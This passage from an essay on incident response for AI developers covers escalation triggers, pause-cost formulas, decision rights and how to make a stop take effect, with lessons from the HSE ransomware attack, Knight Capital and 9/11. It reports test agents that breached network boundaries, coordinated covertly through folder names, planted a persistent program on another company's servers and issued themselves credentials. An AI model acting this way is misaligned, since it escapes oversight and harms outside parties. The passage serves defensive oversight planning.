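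The incentives also discourage escalation. A responder who wakes a director over a false alarm has made a visible mistake that is clearly hers. If she doesn't escalate, the alert will usually turn out to be false and nobody will ask about it. If it was real, she will share the blame with whoever designed the test, the network and the monitor. And if she escalates a real alert and prevents the harm, nothing happens, which can look much like a false alarm. Even someone who cares about the company will therefore tend to escalate less often than the company would want.

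Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that since September OpenAI has been introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. A new channel makes it easier to pass on a warning, but it reduces the personal risk of doing so only if managers treat a mistaken report as part of the job.

### The Irish health service, March to May 2021

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) runs the country's public health services, with about 130,000 staff and more than 70,000 computers and other devices. In May 2021 criminals encrypted most of its systems with ransomware, software that locks files to demand payment. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review commissioned by the HSE's board, draws on 81 interviews and more than 2,500 documents and other records. It uses letters in place of the hospitals' names.

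The attack began on 18 March, when a member of staff opened an infected spreadsheet. At least eight warnings followed before the ransomware ran at about 01:00 on Friday 14 May.

| Date | Warning | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Antivirus software detects two tools common among ransomware groups on the first infected computer | Apparently nobody | The software was set only to monitor, so it did not block them |
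| 7 May | Antivirus software finds one of these tools, Cobalt Strike, on six HSE servers | Nobody at the HSE until 12 May | Nothing for five days |
| 10 May | Hospital C's antivirus software finds Cobalt Strike on two systems | Hospital C, which asks its security supplier for advice | The supplier calls the risk low, and the hospital does not investigate |
| 11 May | Hospital A's antivirus software deletes malicious files on several systems | Hospital A | The hospital hires incident specialists on 12 May |
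| 12 May | The HSE's security supplier reports alerts on two servers and asks for a full scan | HSE security operations team | The team runs the scans the same day |
| 12 May, late evening | Hospital A reports a break-in and suspects that it comes from the HSE | Office of the HSE's chief information officer | HSE staff investigate and decide that the threat comes from Hospital A |
| 13 May | The supplier reports unhandled threats on at least 16 systems since 7 May | HSE security operations team | The team asks colleagues to restart servers |
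| 13 May | The Department of Health's supplier warns it of a possible attack | Department of Health | The department calls in outside help and blocks most of the attack |

The HSE missed the March alert at the first stage, noticing. It had no team watching its antivirus alerts around the clock, and only about 15 full-time posts in cybersecurity, two of them filled by students. After the alert, the attacker did nothing significant until 7 May, so the HSE had five weeks to find one infected computer.

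By 12 May people were reading the warnings. The supplier asked for a scan, and the security operations team ran one. A day later the supplier listed 16 systems, and the team arranged for servers to be restarted. These steps would have been reasonable for a maintenance request, but the HSE had a contract for emergency incident response and nobody used it. According to PwC, this was because staff lacked the expertise to see what the detections meant and had no procedure to guide them. This is close to Turner's account of a warning without a category.

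Hospital C passed its warning on to its supplier, which wrongly replied that the antivirus software had dealt with the threat. The software had failed to isolate the malicious files.

Hospital A's warning was the best because it arrived about 25 hours before the ransomware ran, the hospital had already brought in specialists, and it asked about two network addresses. HSE staff found that both addresses belonged to the HSE's own servers. At 12:47 on 13 May, one staff member still wrote that the HSE was "under threat from Hospital A, not the other way around". PwC does not explain how staff reached that conclusion. They did not connect Hospital A's report with the supplier's emails, although both had reached the HSE within a day.

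The way the health service was organised made this kind of connection unlikely. Hospitals A and C shared a network with the HSE but were voluntary hospitals, which the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) notes are separate legal entities. Nobody senior at the HSE was responsible for cybersecurity as a whole. A forum for discussing security risks had closed by August 2019 and was not replaced. The HSE's senior security specialist was busy checking the new COVID-19 vaccination system. One interviewee described asking for changes to security tools as "a war of attrition", and people who expect that may well stop asking.

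The same organisation moved fast early on 14 May. Hospitals began reporting locked systems at 02:50. Staff found encryption in the HSE's data centre at 04:36 and invoked the critical incident process at 04:41. By 05:10 they were on a call, where they decided to disconnect the national network. Staff escalated within five minutes once the event was plainly a critical incident, but by then the ransomware had been running for more than three and a half hours.

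The HSE's management reported that the attack encrypted 80% of its IT environment. The Stack reports that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, including surgery and radiotherapy. The Comptroller and Auditor General reports that the HSE took 57 days to identify the attack, compared with an average of 207, and 130 days to resolve it, compared with an average of 70. The HSE identified the attack only because the attacker revealed it, so the 57-day figure makes its detection look better than it was.

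PwC judges that the HSE would probably have avoided widespread encryption if it had responded as Hospital A and the Department of Health did. That is plausible, but Hospital A already had a suitable security tool in place, and it would have been difficult to protect the HSE's far larger network in the last 25 hours. The argument is stronger for the alerts of 7 May, which left almost a week to respond.

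### Writing a trigger

A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that requires a stated action. For example, the HSE could have required the duty engineer to telephone the emergency response firm within an hour if antivirus software reported an intrusion tool on any server. The engineer wouldn't have needed to know what Cobalt Strike was, and she wouldn't have had to defend the call afterwards, because the rule required it.

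The condition for escalating should describe something that two people reading the same log would agree on. "An agent has contacted a machine that is not on its task's list" meets this standard. "Seriously misaligned behaviour" does not, because the responder would have to reach a conclusion before she could raise the question. OpenAI is writing triggers for attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and circumvention of another organisation's security. Including attempts is sensible, since an agent that fails has still shown what it is looking for. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) collects the views of outside security experts, who would add scanning, unexpected use of credentials and signs that an agent is trying to keep its access. They also want responders to isolate the agent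 and investigate before anyone restores its access.

These example triggers for a company that tests AI agents are invented.

| Severity | Observable condition | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent asks for something its task rules out, and a control refuses | The owner of the run reads the log and records an explanation | Next working day |
| 2 | An agent leaves messages for other runs, or a control refuses the same run three times | The on-call responder tells the security and safety leads | 1 hour |
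| 3 | An agent reaches a network, account or machine outside its task | Security, safety and research staff investigate, and pause the run unless they can show that the alert is false | 30 minutes |
| 4 | An agent gains administrator rights, or acts on another organisation's systems without permission | The on-call responder pauses the run, then investigates | At once |

The deadline runs from when the system sends the alert. If it ran from when somebody read the alert, an unread alert would never pass its deadline.

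Under these rules, the message board would have reached the security leads in May, regardless of what the team that saw it thought. The three-refusals condition is there because of Vaughan, so that small deviations add up to an escalation even when each has a good explanation.

In a hacking test, many of these conditions would fire constantly unless the designer lists the allowed machines and methods before the test starts. The responder in the invented Sunday-morning case needed such a list.

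No list of triggers will cover everything. In July, the agents wrote their messages as folder names, which few people would have thought to include. To cover part of the gap, the list can also include a rule that any alert the on-call responder cannot explain within 30 minutes moves up one level.

The action has to be as concrete as the condition. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, written for customers who build on its models, is a reasonable example to follow. It says that when OpenAI blocks a conversation, the customer should stop sending further actions, avoid retrying automatically, keep the records, and have a person compare what the agent did with what it was meant to do, but it sets no deadline for these steps. It also warns that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a problem, so stopping the agent does not undo it.

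### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

After the incident OpenAI extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluation of its frontier models, and attached rules for the people who receive the alerts:

- Once a monitor has surfaced concerning activity, the system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes.
- The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page responders at any hour of any day. Those responders may end the experiment.
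- If the paged teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

In August OpenAI was also building a system to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

The third rule is an automatic pause rule, under which the run stops unless somebody can make a case for continuing. A responder who is still puzzled after half an hour no longer has to persuade anyone to stop the run, as they would have had to on 27 June.

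The two half-hours can run consecutively, so an alert that takes 30 minutes to reach staff and another 30 to investigate allows an hour of activity before the pause, plus the time the pause takes to work. The first half-hour is a target, and it starts only once the monitor has detected something.

AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes a system that OpenAI used before the incident to monitor agents inside the company. It gave each interaction a severity level within 30 minutes of its end and alerted the safety and security teams to anomalies. OpenAI therefore already had fast alerting in one part of the company while agents were breaking out of another.

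One difficulty with the new rule's wording is that "false" could mean two things. If an alert is false only when the reported behaviour did not happen, the rule would have required a pause after the 27 June alert, because agents really had swept the network. If responders may also call an alert false when they consider the behaviour harmless, the same staff could have reached the same answer within the half-hour. OpenAI could settle this by requiring the pause whenever the behaviour took place and the test's written limits did not allow it.

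The other difficulty is that the 30-minute rules may not cover every alert. OpenAI describes them as part of its monitoring of models' reasoning. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July came from other monitoring, including a cybersecurity tool. OpenAI plans a wider protocol for anything that automated monitoring or an employee detects, but its August report gives no time limits for that protocol.

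OpenAI's system has since become more elaborate. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four automated layers that come before the human response: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. This filtering should reduce the number of pointless pages, but it also gives software more chances to dismiss a real warning before any person sees it. The company's tests on recorded incidents and its audits of current traffic therefore matter a good deal.

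OpenAI has also begun to put some of the burden of proof on the people who want to train a model. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The proposed guidelines cover operational practice and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

The best-known policies of other leading developers do not set out when an on-call responder should pause a misbehaving run. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously to a named officer, which lowers the personal risk of speaking up but is too slow for a live alert. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, uses alert thresholds for capabilities, so that a worrying test result leads to a response plan. Both versions predate the July incident,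 and companies may have stricter unpublished rules. Hugging Face's new practice of paging someone within minutes is at least as fast as OpenAI's, but the published description does not cover what happens if the person paged is unsure.

### When a pause is worth its cost

Suppose pausing a run costs *C* dollars an hour, investigating an alert takes *T* hours, and a real incident does *H* dollars of harm if the activity continues. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real.

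If the company pauses and the alert is false, it has wasted *CT*. If it continues and the alert is real, it suffers *H*. The expected loss from pausing is therefore (1 − *p*)*CT*, and the expected loss from continuing is *pH*. Pausing is better when *pH* is larger than (1 − *p*)*CT*, which means when

*p* > *CT* / (*CT* + *H*)

With invented figures of *C* = $20,000, *T* = 4 hours and *H* = $5 million, a needless pause costs $80,000. The threshold is 80,000 / 5,080,000, or about 1.6%, so the company should pause even if it expects 62 of every 63 such alerts to be false.

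Even with a record of past alerts, a responder is unlikely to know whether the probability that an alert is real is 1% or 3%. If the last 60 alerts of this type were all false, the true rate could still be as high as 5%. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1.6%, the company would need roughly 190 consecutive false alarms of the same type. Few companies will have such a record for a new kind of behaviour.

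The threshold depends heavily on whether a run can be paused and resumed. In the invented case at the start, ending the run would have lost four days of computing. At the same hourly cost, a mistaken stop would cost $1.92 million, which raises the threshold to about 28%. A company that saves the state of its runs often enough that a pause loses hours of computing, not days, can reasonably stop on much weaker evidence.

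The formula also shows how far the responder's interests can differ from the company's. If she weighs a needless pause ten times as heavily, relative to the harm, as the company does, her threshold is about 14%. Between 1.6% and 14%, the company would want her to pause but she would prefer not to.

OpenAI's rule gives responders half an hour to check an alert before it requires a pause. Compared with an immediate pause, this saves at most half an hour of lost work on each false alarm, or $10,000 in the example. On each real alarm, it gives the agents up to half an hour to do damage. If one severe alert in 50 is real, the wait is worthwhile only when a real incident does less than $490,000 of damage in that time. That may be true of an agent leaving notes on a server, but it is doubtful for one that already has administrator rights, which is why the fourth level in the table pauses first.

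### Alert fatigue

A company that follows the 1.6% rule will find that nearly all its pauses were unnecessary, and its staff will notice. In a 1995 experiment on unreliable alarms by James Bliss and colleagues, most participants answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true. Staff who treated a 1.6% alarm this way would ignore nearly all its warnings, which would be disastrous if one they ignored was real. Doctors behave similarly. A 2006 review of studies by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerised warnings about prescriptions. Many of those warnings were of little use, so overriding them was often right, but the habit makes it easier to dismiss a warning that matters.

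The formula can include fatigue as an extra cost *F* for each false pause, because each one makes the next alert a little less likely to get a proper response. If *F* is $100,000, an invented figure, the threshold rises from 1.6% to about 3.5%. The true value is unknown and surely differs between teams. Fatigue is a reason to be more selective about the most serious alerts, but it hardly justifies waiting until an incident is probable.

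An automatic pause rule gives some protection, because the pause does not depend on whether a tired responder believes the alert. But she can still avoid the pause by declaring the alert false, and after 50 false alerts she may do so within two minutes. She should therefore have to write down why she judged it false, and someone else should re-examine a sample of dismissed alerts each week.

The number of alerts matters as well. Suppose a company receives 100 alerts a week and 0.5% of them are real. Under the formula, the company shouldn't pause for any of them, since 0.5% is below the threshold. It would then have a $5 million incident about every two weeks. Pausing for all 100 alerts would cost even more, nearly $8 million a week. Neither choice is acceptable, so the company needs either a cheaper response than a full pause, such as cutting an agent's network access while its other work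 continues, or a detector that separates real alerts from false ones more reliably.

### Harms without a price

The calculation needs a figure for *H*, but some harms, such as deaths or a permanent loss of control, don't have one. Treating *H* as unlimited lowers the threshold to zero, so the company must pause for every alert, even absurd ones. But a responder who picks a convenient number can use the formula to justify whatever she wanted to do.

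It is often easier to calculate the level of harm below which continuing is cheaper. If *p* is the probability that the alert is real, that level is *CT*(1 − *p*)/*p*. With the same invented costs and a 1% probability, it is $7.92 million. The responder then has to ask whether she is confident that the damage would stay below about $8 million. She may well be if the agent is confined to one test machine, but she has no good reason to be if agents have working credentials to another company's systems.

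A company bears the whole cost of a pause, but much of the harm from an incident may fall on others, as it did on Hugging Face. If the company counts only its own likely losses, *H* is too small and the threshold too high. Written triggers can correct for this by requiring a pause whenever agents touch an outside system, whatever the estimated cost. Some of those pauses will cost the company more than they save it, and a manager who looks only at the cost of lost computing will eventually propose dropping the rule.

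## Deciding who may order a stop, and making the stop work

A responder who knows that a run should stop also needs the authority to order the stop and the tools to carry it out. A company can settle who has that authority in advance by writing down decision rights, which state who may make each decision and who makes it if that person does not answer. Without them, people tend to investigate, consult or wait while the run continues.

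### Knight Capital: looking for the fault before stopping the system

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order-routing software began making trades that no customer had asked for. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

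According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician installing new software had missed one of eight servers. An obsolete program on that server kept sending orders after it had filled them. Senior staff noticed large holdings building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen did not display limits, and nobody had connected the limit to anything that could halt trading.

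Technology staff then searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made the obsolete program run on those servers too.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and that its technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The SEC does not say whether anyone suggested disconnecting the system, or who would have had to approve it.

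Knight's engineers did not need to understand the fault to disconnect the router. Disconnecting it would have cost Knight some business that morning, but little compared with the $10 million a minute it was losing. But engineers usually respond to a fault by finding the cause and fixing it, and nobody had told these engineers to stop the system first. AI companies should expect that their own engineers will also look for the cause first. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders appear to have spent most of five and a half hours working out what an alert meant before they stopped the runs.

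### Air traffic control: everyone waiting for someone else

On 11 September 2001 hijackers took over four airliners. The last, United 93, turned towards Washington. The staff of the 9/11 Commission, the independent US inquiry into the attacks, used recordings to reconstruct the response of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control.

At about 9:36 controllers in Cleveland asked the FAA's national Command Center whether anyone had requested military fighters for United 93, and offered to call a nearby base themselves. The Command Center replied that people well above the controllers had to make that decision and were working on it. Thirteen minutes later, someone at the Command Center raised the question with headquarters and said somebody would have to decide within about ten minutes. An official there answered that "everybody just left the room". At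 9:53 two senior officials were discussing whether to request fighters. Nobody at headquarters had done so by 10:03, when United 93 crashed in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back.

Nobody had refused Cleveland's request either. A refusal would have helped the controllers more than being told that others were working on it, because they could have argued or called the base anyway.

The Command Center's staff were capable of acting alone. At 9:25 a manager there asked headquarters whether to stop all take-offs nationwide, and while executives discussed it, the Command Center ordered the stop. After a plane hit the Pentagon, its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport, which nobody had ever done before. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely.

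A likely reason for the difference is that the Command Center controlled take-offs and landings itself, whereas fighters belonged to another organisation. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company who would end a run without asking may wait for permission to call another company whose systems the agents have entered. Decision rights should therefore cover that call too.

### The order that did not reach the pilots

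Later that morning, the opposite happened. Leaders made a decision quickly, but it did not reach the people who were supposed to carry it out. The 9/11 Commission gives these times:

- Between 10:10 and 10:15 Vice President Dick Cheney, in a shelter under the White House, authorised fighters to engage an aircraft that he believed was approaching Washington.
- Between 10:14 and 10:19 an officer at the White House repeatedly passed the authorisation to the Pentagon's command centre.
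- At 10:31 it reached the air defence sector that was directing the fighters, as a chat message.
- At 10:39 Cheney told the Secretary of Defense that the pilots had the order and that he understood they had already brought down a couple of aircraft.

The pilots under that sector's direction never received the message. Their only orders were to identify aircraft by type and tail number. The sector's commander told the Commission that he had not passed the message on because he was unaware of its ramifications. Two of his officers were unsure what pilots should do with it. American RadioWorks' *The Hijackings* reports that military officials also said the pilots had no specific targets yet, and nobody could tell them simply to shoot down any commercial plane.

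Their hesitation is understandable. The message came in the vice president's name, but orders to use force normally go from the president through the Secretary of Defense to the commander. The message also did not identify an aircraft, and about twenty minutes earlier the sector had told its pilots they did not have clearance to shoot.

The authorisation took 16 to 21 minutes to reach the sector. The Commission estimates that United 93 would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23 if it had not crashed, at least eight minutes before the message arrived.

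It may be just as well that the order went no further. At about 10:30 the White House received a report of another hijacked aircraft a few miles away. Cheney again gave permission to shoot, but the aircraft turned out to be a medical helicopter.

A different group of fighters did have permission to shoot. They began taking off from Andrews Air Force Base at 10:42, on instructions relayed by telephone through the Secret Service. Their orders left the decision to shoot to the lead pilot. The president and vice president told the Commission they had not known about these fighters. For part of the morning, two groups of armed fighters were flying over the same city under contradictory orders.

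An AI company could end up in a similar position if a research manager told staff to keep some runs going for study while the security team was ending them. To avoid this, one person should issue all the stop orders. Each order should name the runs, the action, and the person who will carry it out. That person should report back when the agents have stopped, not just acknowledge reading the order.

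### Colonial Pipeline: a control room that could act

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021 criminals encrypted its office computers and demanded a ransom. The company's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told Congress in written evidence (*Testimony of Joseph Blount*, 2021) that an employee found the ransom note just before 5:00 on the morning of 7 May and told the operations supervisor in the control centre, who ordered the pipeline to stop. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that all 5,500 miles were closed.

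Blount emphasises that the shutdown took about 15 minutes, but it finished about 70 minutes after the note was discovered, and he does not explain how staff spent the first 55. Still, the company closed its whole system, which had 260 delivery points in 13 states and Washington, D.C., before most of its managers would have been at work.

Blount attributes this to training and to a rule that anyone in the company may stop work if they believe the system is unsafe. In oral evidence, published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), he credited the control-room supervisor with the decision. At another point he referred to "my decision and the employees' decision", so the supervisor may not have acted entirely alone.

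Blount told the committee that the company's emergency process contained no guidance on whether to pay a ransom. He decided that evening to negotiate, and the company paid $4.4 million the next day. Colonial had settled in advance who could stop the pipeline, but the decision about payment went to Blount and took most of a day. A slower decision may be appropriate for a payment to criminals, which nobody can take back.

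### The Incident Command System

An organisation that has decided who may stop a run still needs to decide who directs the dozens of people who join the response afterwards. For this, many organisations use a version of the Incident Command System, which American fire services developed after severe California wildfires in the 1970s. Several agencies had fought those fires together without a clear leader or a basic chain of command, according to Firehouse's *Introduction to Incident Management System*.

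At an AI company it would work roughly like this:

1. The first qualified person to respond takes command and tells everyone so. She sets an objective, such as ending the agents' internet access within the hour, and does every job herself at first.
2. As the work grows, she gives parts of it to others. An operations lead carries out the containment. A planning lead collects what the team knows and works out what it will need next. A communication lead briefs executives and outside companies. In a large incident, other people look after equipment and costs.
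3. Each person directs only a few others, usually between three and seven. If nine engineers report to the operations lead, she splits them into two teams, each with its own leader.
4. Command changes hands explicitly. A vice-president who joins the call does not take over by joining it. The outgoing commander briefs a successor, the successor accepts, and they announce the change and the time it takes effect.

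Vendrell notes in a guide for security managers that one person can do all the main jobs in a small incident. But someone always holds command. Moore (2006), in *Managing Disaster*, describes the commander as responsible for identifying and achieving all the strategic goals.

Bigley and Roberts (2001), in *The Incident Command System*, examined how an American fire department made such a rigid-looking hierarchy work in fast-moving emergencies. They found that commanders kept rebuilding the hierarchy during an incident, setting up only the parts they needed and moving people between jobs. Decisions passed informally to whoever had the relevant expertise, although the formal ranks stayed the same. When a plan failed, crews could pull back and reorganise. Firefighters could also improvise with their tools and routines, within limits, and they worked constantly to keep a shared understanding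 of the fire.

Letting decisions pass informally to people who know the system is particularly useful in AI incidents, where the commander may know little about it. An engineer who knows the package server can decide how to disconnect it, while the commander remains responsible for getting it done. But Bigley and Roberts studied professional firefighters who trained together, and an AI company may be bringing together researchers and security staff who have never met.

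That difference matters to the system's critics. In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, Buck, Trainor and Aguirre drew on the work of federal search-and-rescue teams in nine disasters. (NIMS is the national framework the US government used to spread the system.) They concluded that the system works best when its users already form a community, the demands are routine for them, and few new groups or ways of working form during the disaster. OpenAI's incident met none of these conditions well.

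The commander of an AI response often needs answers that nobody has yet. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has the same problem in epidemics. The IBM Center for The Business of Government found in a case study that the CDC had tried to use the standard model but revised it substantially, because the agency has to produce authoritative knowledge during a crisis. An AI developer also has to do research while it responds, for example to find out why agents meant to work separately are cooperating. The researchers should report to the commander, but the commander should not be able to overrule their findings because they are inconvenient.

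A writer for the trade site FireRescue1 goes further and argues that command and control of disasters has never worked, because it assumes events are predictable. That seems too strong, since the fire department in the 2001 study used the hierarchy to cope with unpredictable fires. Bailey (2016), in *The Efficacy of Incident Management Teams and Emergent Multi-Organizational Networks*, notes that people dispute the system's effectiveness and apply it inconsistently, which makes it hard to tell whether failures come from the system or from how people use it. An AI company can reasonably adopt the single commander and the explicit transfer of command while keeping the rest of the structure loose.

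### A decision-rights table for an AI developer

Stopping an AI system can do damage. Saul (2025) manages a team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers during security incidents. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, he warns that customers often improvise containment and do more harm than the attacker, for example by ending an agent and corrupting data that other systems depend on. He recommends working out the business cost of each option beforehand and naming who has the authority to accept it.

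The table below is an invented example. The executive on duty is one of several senior managers who take turns being available at any hour.

| Decision | Who decides | Who is consulted | Time limit | Who decides if that person is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending one run | On-call responder | Owner of the run, if awake | 30 minutes from the alert, or at once if agents have administrator rights | Second on-call responder, after which the run stops automatically |
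| Halting a class of evaluations | Incident commander | Head of evaluations | 30 minutes from the request | On-call responder |
| Cutting network access | Security lead on duty | Engineer who knows what else uses the connection | 15 minutes from the request | Incident commander, then the on-call responder |
| Shutting down a model family | Executive on duty | Incident commander, research lead, and product lead if customers use the models | 2 hours from the request | Incident commander |
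| Telling affected parties | Incident commander | Legal and security leads | 2 hours from the first evidence that agents touched an outside system | Security lead on duty |
| Approving a restart | Senior safety manager who does not run the affected project | Incident commander, and everyone who investigated earlier alerts | None | A deputy named in advance; otherwise everything stays stopped |

The people in the third column can advise on the decision but cannot veto it. If a run's owner doesn't answer, the responder goes ahead without them.

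When the usual decision-maker is missing, the authority to order any of the four kinds of stop passes to someone closer to the incident. A restart needs the manager or the deputy. If neither is available, nothing restarts, so the company cannot continue by default while people are asleep.

"Unreachable" should include people who answer the telephone but do not make a decision. FAA headquarters, for example, was in constant contact with the Command Center while United 93 flew towards Washington, but made no decision. If the person contacted does not say yes or no within the time limit, the next person on the list should decide.

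Calling people one after another wastes time. Suppose three people are allowed to make the decision, and each has an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes. Calling them in turn takes half an hour to reduce the chance that nobody has answered to 1 in 125, while calling them all at once takes ten minutes. Whoever answers first makes the decision without waiting for the others. The chance that nobody answers is higher if all three live in the same time zone and the alert comes at 5 a.m., so one of them should live in a different one.

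### What OpenAI has promised

In its August report, OpenAI committed to clarifying who decides whether to pause or end activity, isolate systems, impose containment, notify affected parties and approve restoration. That covers nearly everything in the table. The report does not name the decision-makers or their deputies, and it gives no time limit for most of these decisions.

It is most specific about ending a single experiment, which responders to the most severe alerts may do themselves. That authority would have removed some of the doubt on 27 June. The automatic pause rule is less clear about who acts, because it makes the safety, security and research teams jointly responsible. They could easily wait for one another, as the officials at the FAA did. The company could fix this by naming one person on each shift who must order the pause.

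OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to its leadership, and a board committee that oversees safety and security. Neither is suited to deciding whether to stop a run at three in the morning. The advisory group might be good to consult about a restart, which can usually wait a few days without harm.

### Making sure the agents have stopped

On 19 July OpenAI's responders began ending the ExploitGym runs, and the next day the company blocked the evaluation from running at all. The software that manages large computing jobs often restarts a job that ends unexpectedly, so a responder who only ends the runs she can see may find them running again. She should block new runs first and then end the existing ones.

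Shutting down a model is harder, because copies of it may be running in training, in tests and in colleagues' experiments. OpenAI's staged shutdowns took until 29 July. The company also moved the affected versions into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations, so researchers could not restart them out of habit.

To do this quickly, a company needs a register of every saved version of a model and every model derived from it, listing where each one runs and who owns it. Registers go out of date, and people miss entries, just as Knight's technician missed one of eight servers. A second person should therefore compare the register with an independent record, such as which machines have recently been using computing power. The SEC thought a simple double-check like this could have prevented Knight's losses.

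Ending the agents' runs also doesn't remove what they have set up elsewhere. In July, agents had put a program on Hugging Face's machines that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. If OpenAI had ended all its runs that weekend, the program could have kept checking. On OpenAI's own network, agents could issue themselves new administrator credentials, so cancelling the ones they held would not have kept them out. Before a commander declares a stop complete, someone has to look for programs, accounts and keys that could outlast the runs.

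OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload type, agent type or task, which would save responders from hunting for individual runs. The tools must also work when agents have taken over part of the network. On 19 July, agents gained access to credentials for services that manage secrets, identities and software deployment. OpenAI does not report that the agents tried to block a shutdown, but a tool that relies on those services could fail during an incident like this. The company therefore needs a second way to stop agents, such as cutting off their machines using controls outside the environment the agents can reach.

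Nobody can be sure a stop tool works until someone has used it on a real run. The useful test is to have an ordinary on-call responder, not the tool's designer, stop a harmless run and measure the time from the order to the agents' last action. The time of that last action should come from a record the agents cannot alter.

### When nobody answers

Knight's $2 million limit shows the danger of a control that depends on someone watching a screen. One of the firm's trading groups had software that automatically shut down some of its strategies when losses passed a limit. Knight therefore knew how to build such a stop but had not connected one to the system that failed.

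The automatic stop that OpenAI was building in August could page the first responder immediately, a second responder after five minutes and the incident commander after ten, then stop the run after fifteen. Acknowledging the page should delay the stop by only a limited time, perhaps another fifteen minutes, because people sometimes acknowledge an alarm and go back to sleep.

Suppose this happens at 3 a.m. and nobody reviews the run until 8 a.m. With the same invented costs as in the earlier pause calculation, a mistaken stop costs $100,000, and stopping is worthwhile if more than about 2% of unanswered severe alerts are real. This assumes the software pauses the run rather than ending it.

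An automatic stop that waits for an alert will do nothing if the monitor has failed or if agents have disabled it. For the riskiest tests, a company can require the monitor to report every few minutes that it is working, and pause the test if the reports stop. But an ordinary fault in the monitoring system may then halt every such test at once, which is a reason to use this arrangement only for tests where an hour without monitoring would be dangerous.

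### Should junior staff be able to stop work?

The most obvious objection to giving people the authority to order a stop is that they will use it needlessly. Sceptics can point to the Colonial Pipeline shutdown. The company did not begin returning all its lines to service until the evening of 12 May, and a senator said nearly 16,000 petrol stations were without fuel. By the time of the hearing, investigators had found no evidence that the attackers had reached the network that operates the pipeline.

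Blount told the senators that even a 1% chance of such a breach made the shutdown worthwhile. The formula for pausing a run supports that claim only if a breach would have done at least 99 times as much harm as the shutdown. That is possible, because attackers in control of fuel pipelines might cause deaths, but Blount offered no estimate, and he was defending his company before Congress. The supervisor's decision was reasonable given what anyone knew at six in the morning. Whether the whole pipeline had to stay closed for days is a separate question for senior managers.

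A company can limit the damage by letting junior staff do only what others can quickly undo. Toyota has long let any assembly-line worker pull a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if the two of them cannot solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that workstation. A junior responder at an AI company could likewise pause one run or cut its network access while someone more senior decides whether to end it. The company should accept that some needless pauses will still happen.

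Experienced investigators may worry more about losing evidence, because ending a run can erase the machine's memory. Security teams also sometimes watch an intruder for a while before acting, because an intruder who loses one way in may notice and switch to another. OpenAI's agents found another way out after the company repaired its server in July, which supports the argument against partial measures. That risk is a weaker argument against stopping all the agents at once, because none would still be running to look for another route. If the stop command automatically saves a copy of each machine first, a junior responder can use it without knowing how to preserve evidence. Waiting also puts evidence at risk, because agents that are still running may alter or delete records.

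Someone could also misuse the power to order a stop, for example to hold up a rival team's project. Recording every stop under a named person's account would discourage this. An outsider who stole a responder's credentials could halt work across the company, but limiting each junior responder to stopping one run at a time would contain the damage. A malicious shutdown of a model that serves customers could disrupt thousands of businesses, so it makes sense to require a senior decision or two people's agreement before stopping one.

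The events of 11 September support delegating some decisions and being cautious about delegating others. When the Command Center stopped take-offs without waiting for headquarters, a mistake would have delayed flights. The pilots from Andrews had the authority to shoot down an aircraft, and officials had already mistaken a medical helicopter for a hijacked plane that morning. An on-call responder who pauses a run is in much the same position as the Command Center, if the run can resume.

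## Handing over between shifts without losing what the last team knew

The person who orders a stop on Sunday night will probably be asleep on Monday when a colleague proposes starting the runs again. Whoever is in charge by then can look up which machines are off and which accounts are closed, but will have a harder time finding out what the last team was unsure about, because people tend to write down what they did and leave out their open questions.

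### What the next shift is not told

Temporary fixes, open questions, doubts about the current explanation and promises made to others are especially easy to lose.

Explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil and gas platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 165 people on board and two rescuers. Maintenance workers had taken a pump's relief valve away for servicing and loosely fitted a metal plate in its place. *Effective Shift Handover*, by Plocher, Yin and colleagues, cites Lord Cullen's public inquiry in reporting that nobody recorded this in the control-room log or the maintenance log. At the shift handover, the operators discussed the work on the pump but did not mention the valve. The incoming shift later started the pump, which leaked, and the escaping vapour ignited.

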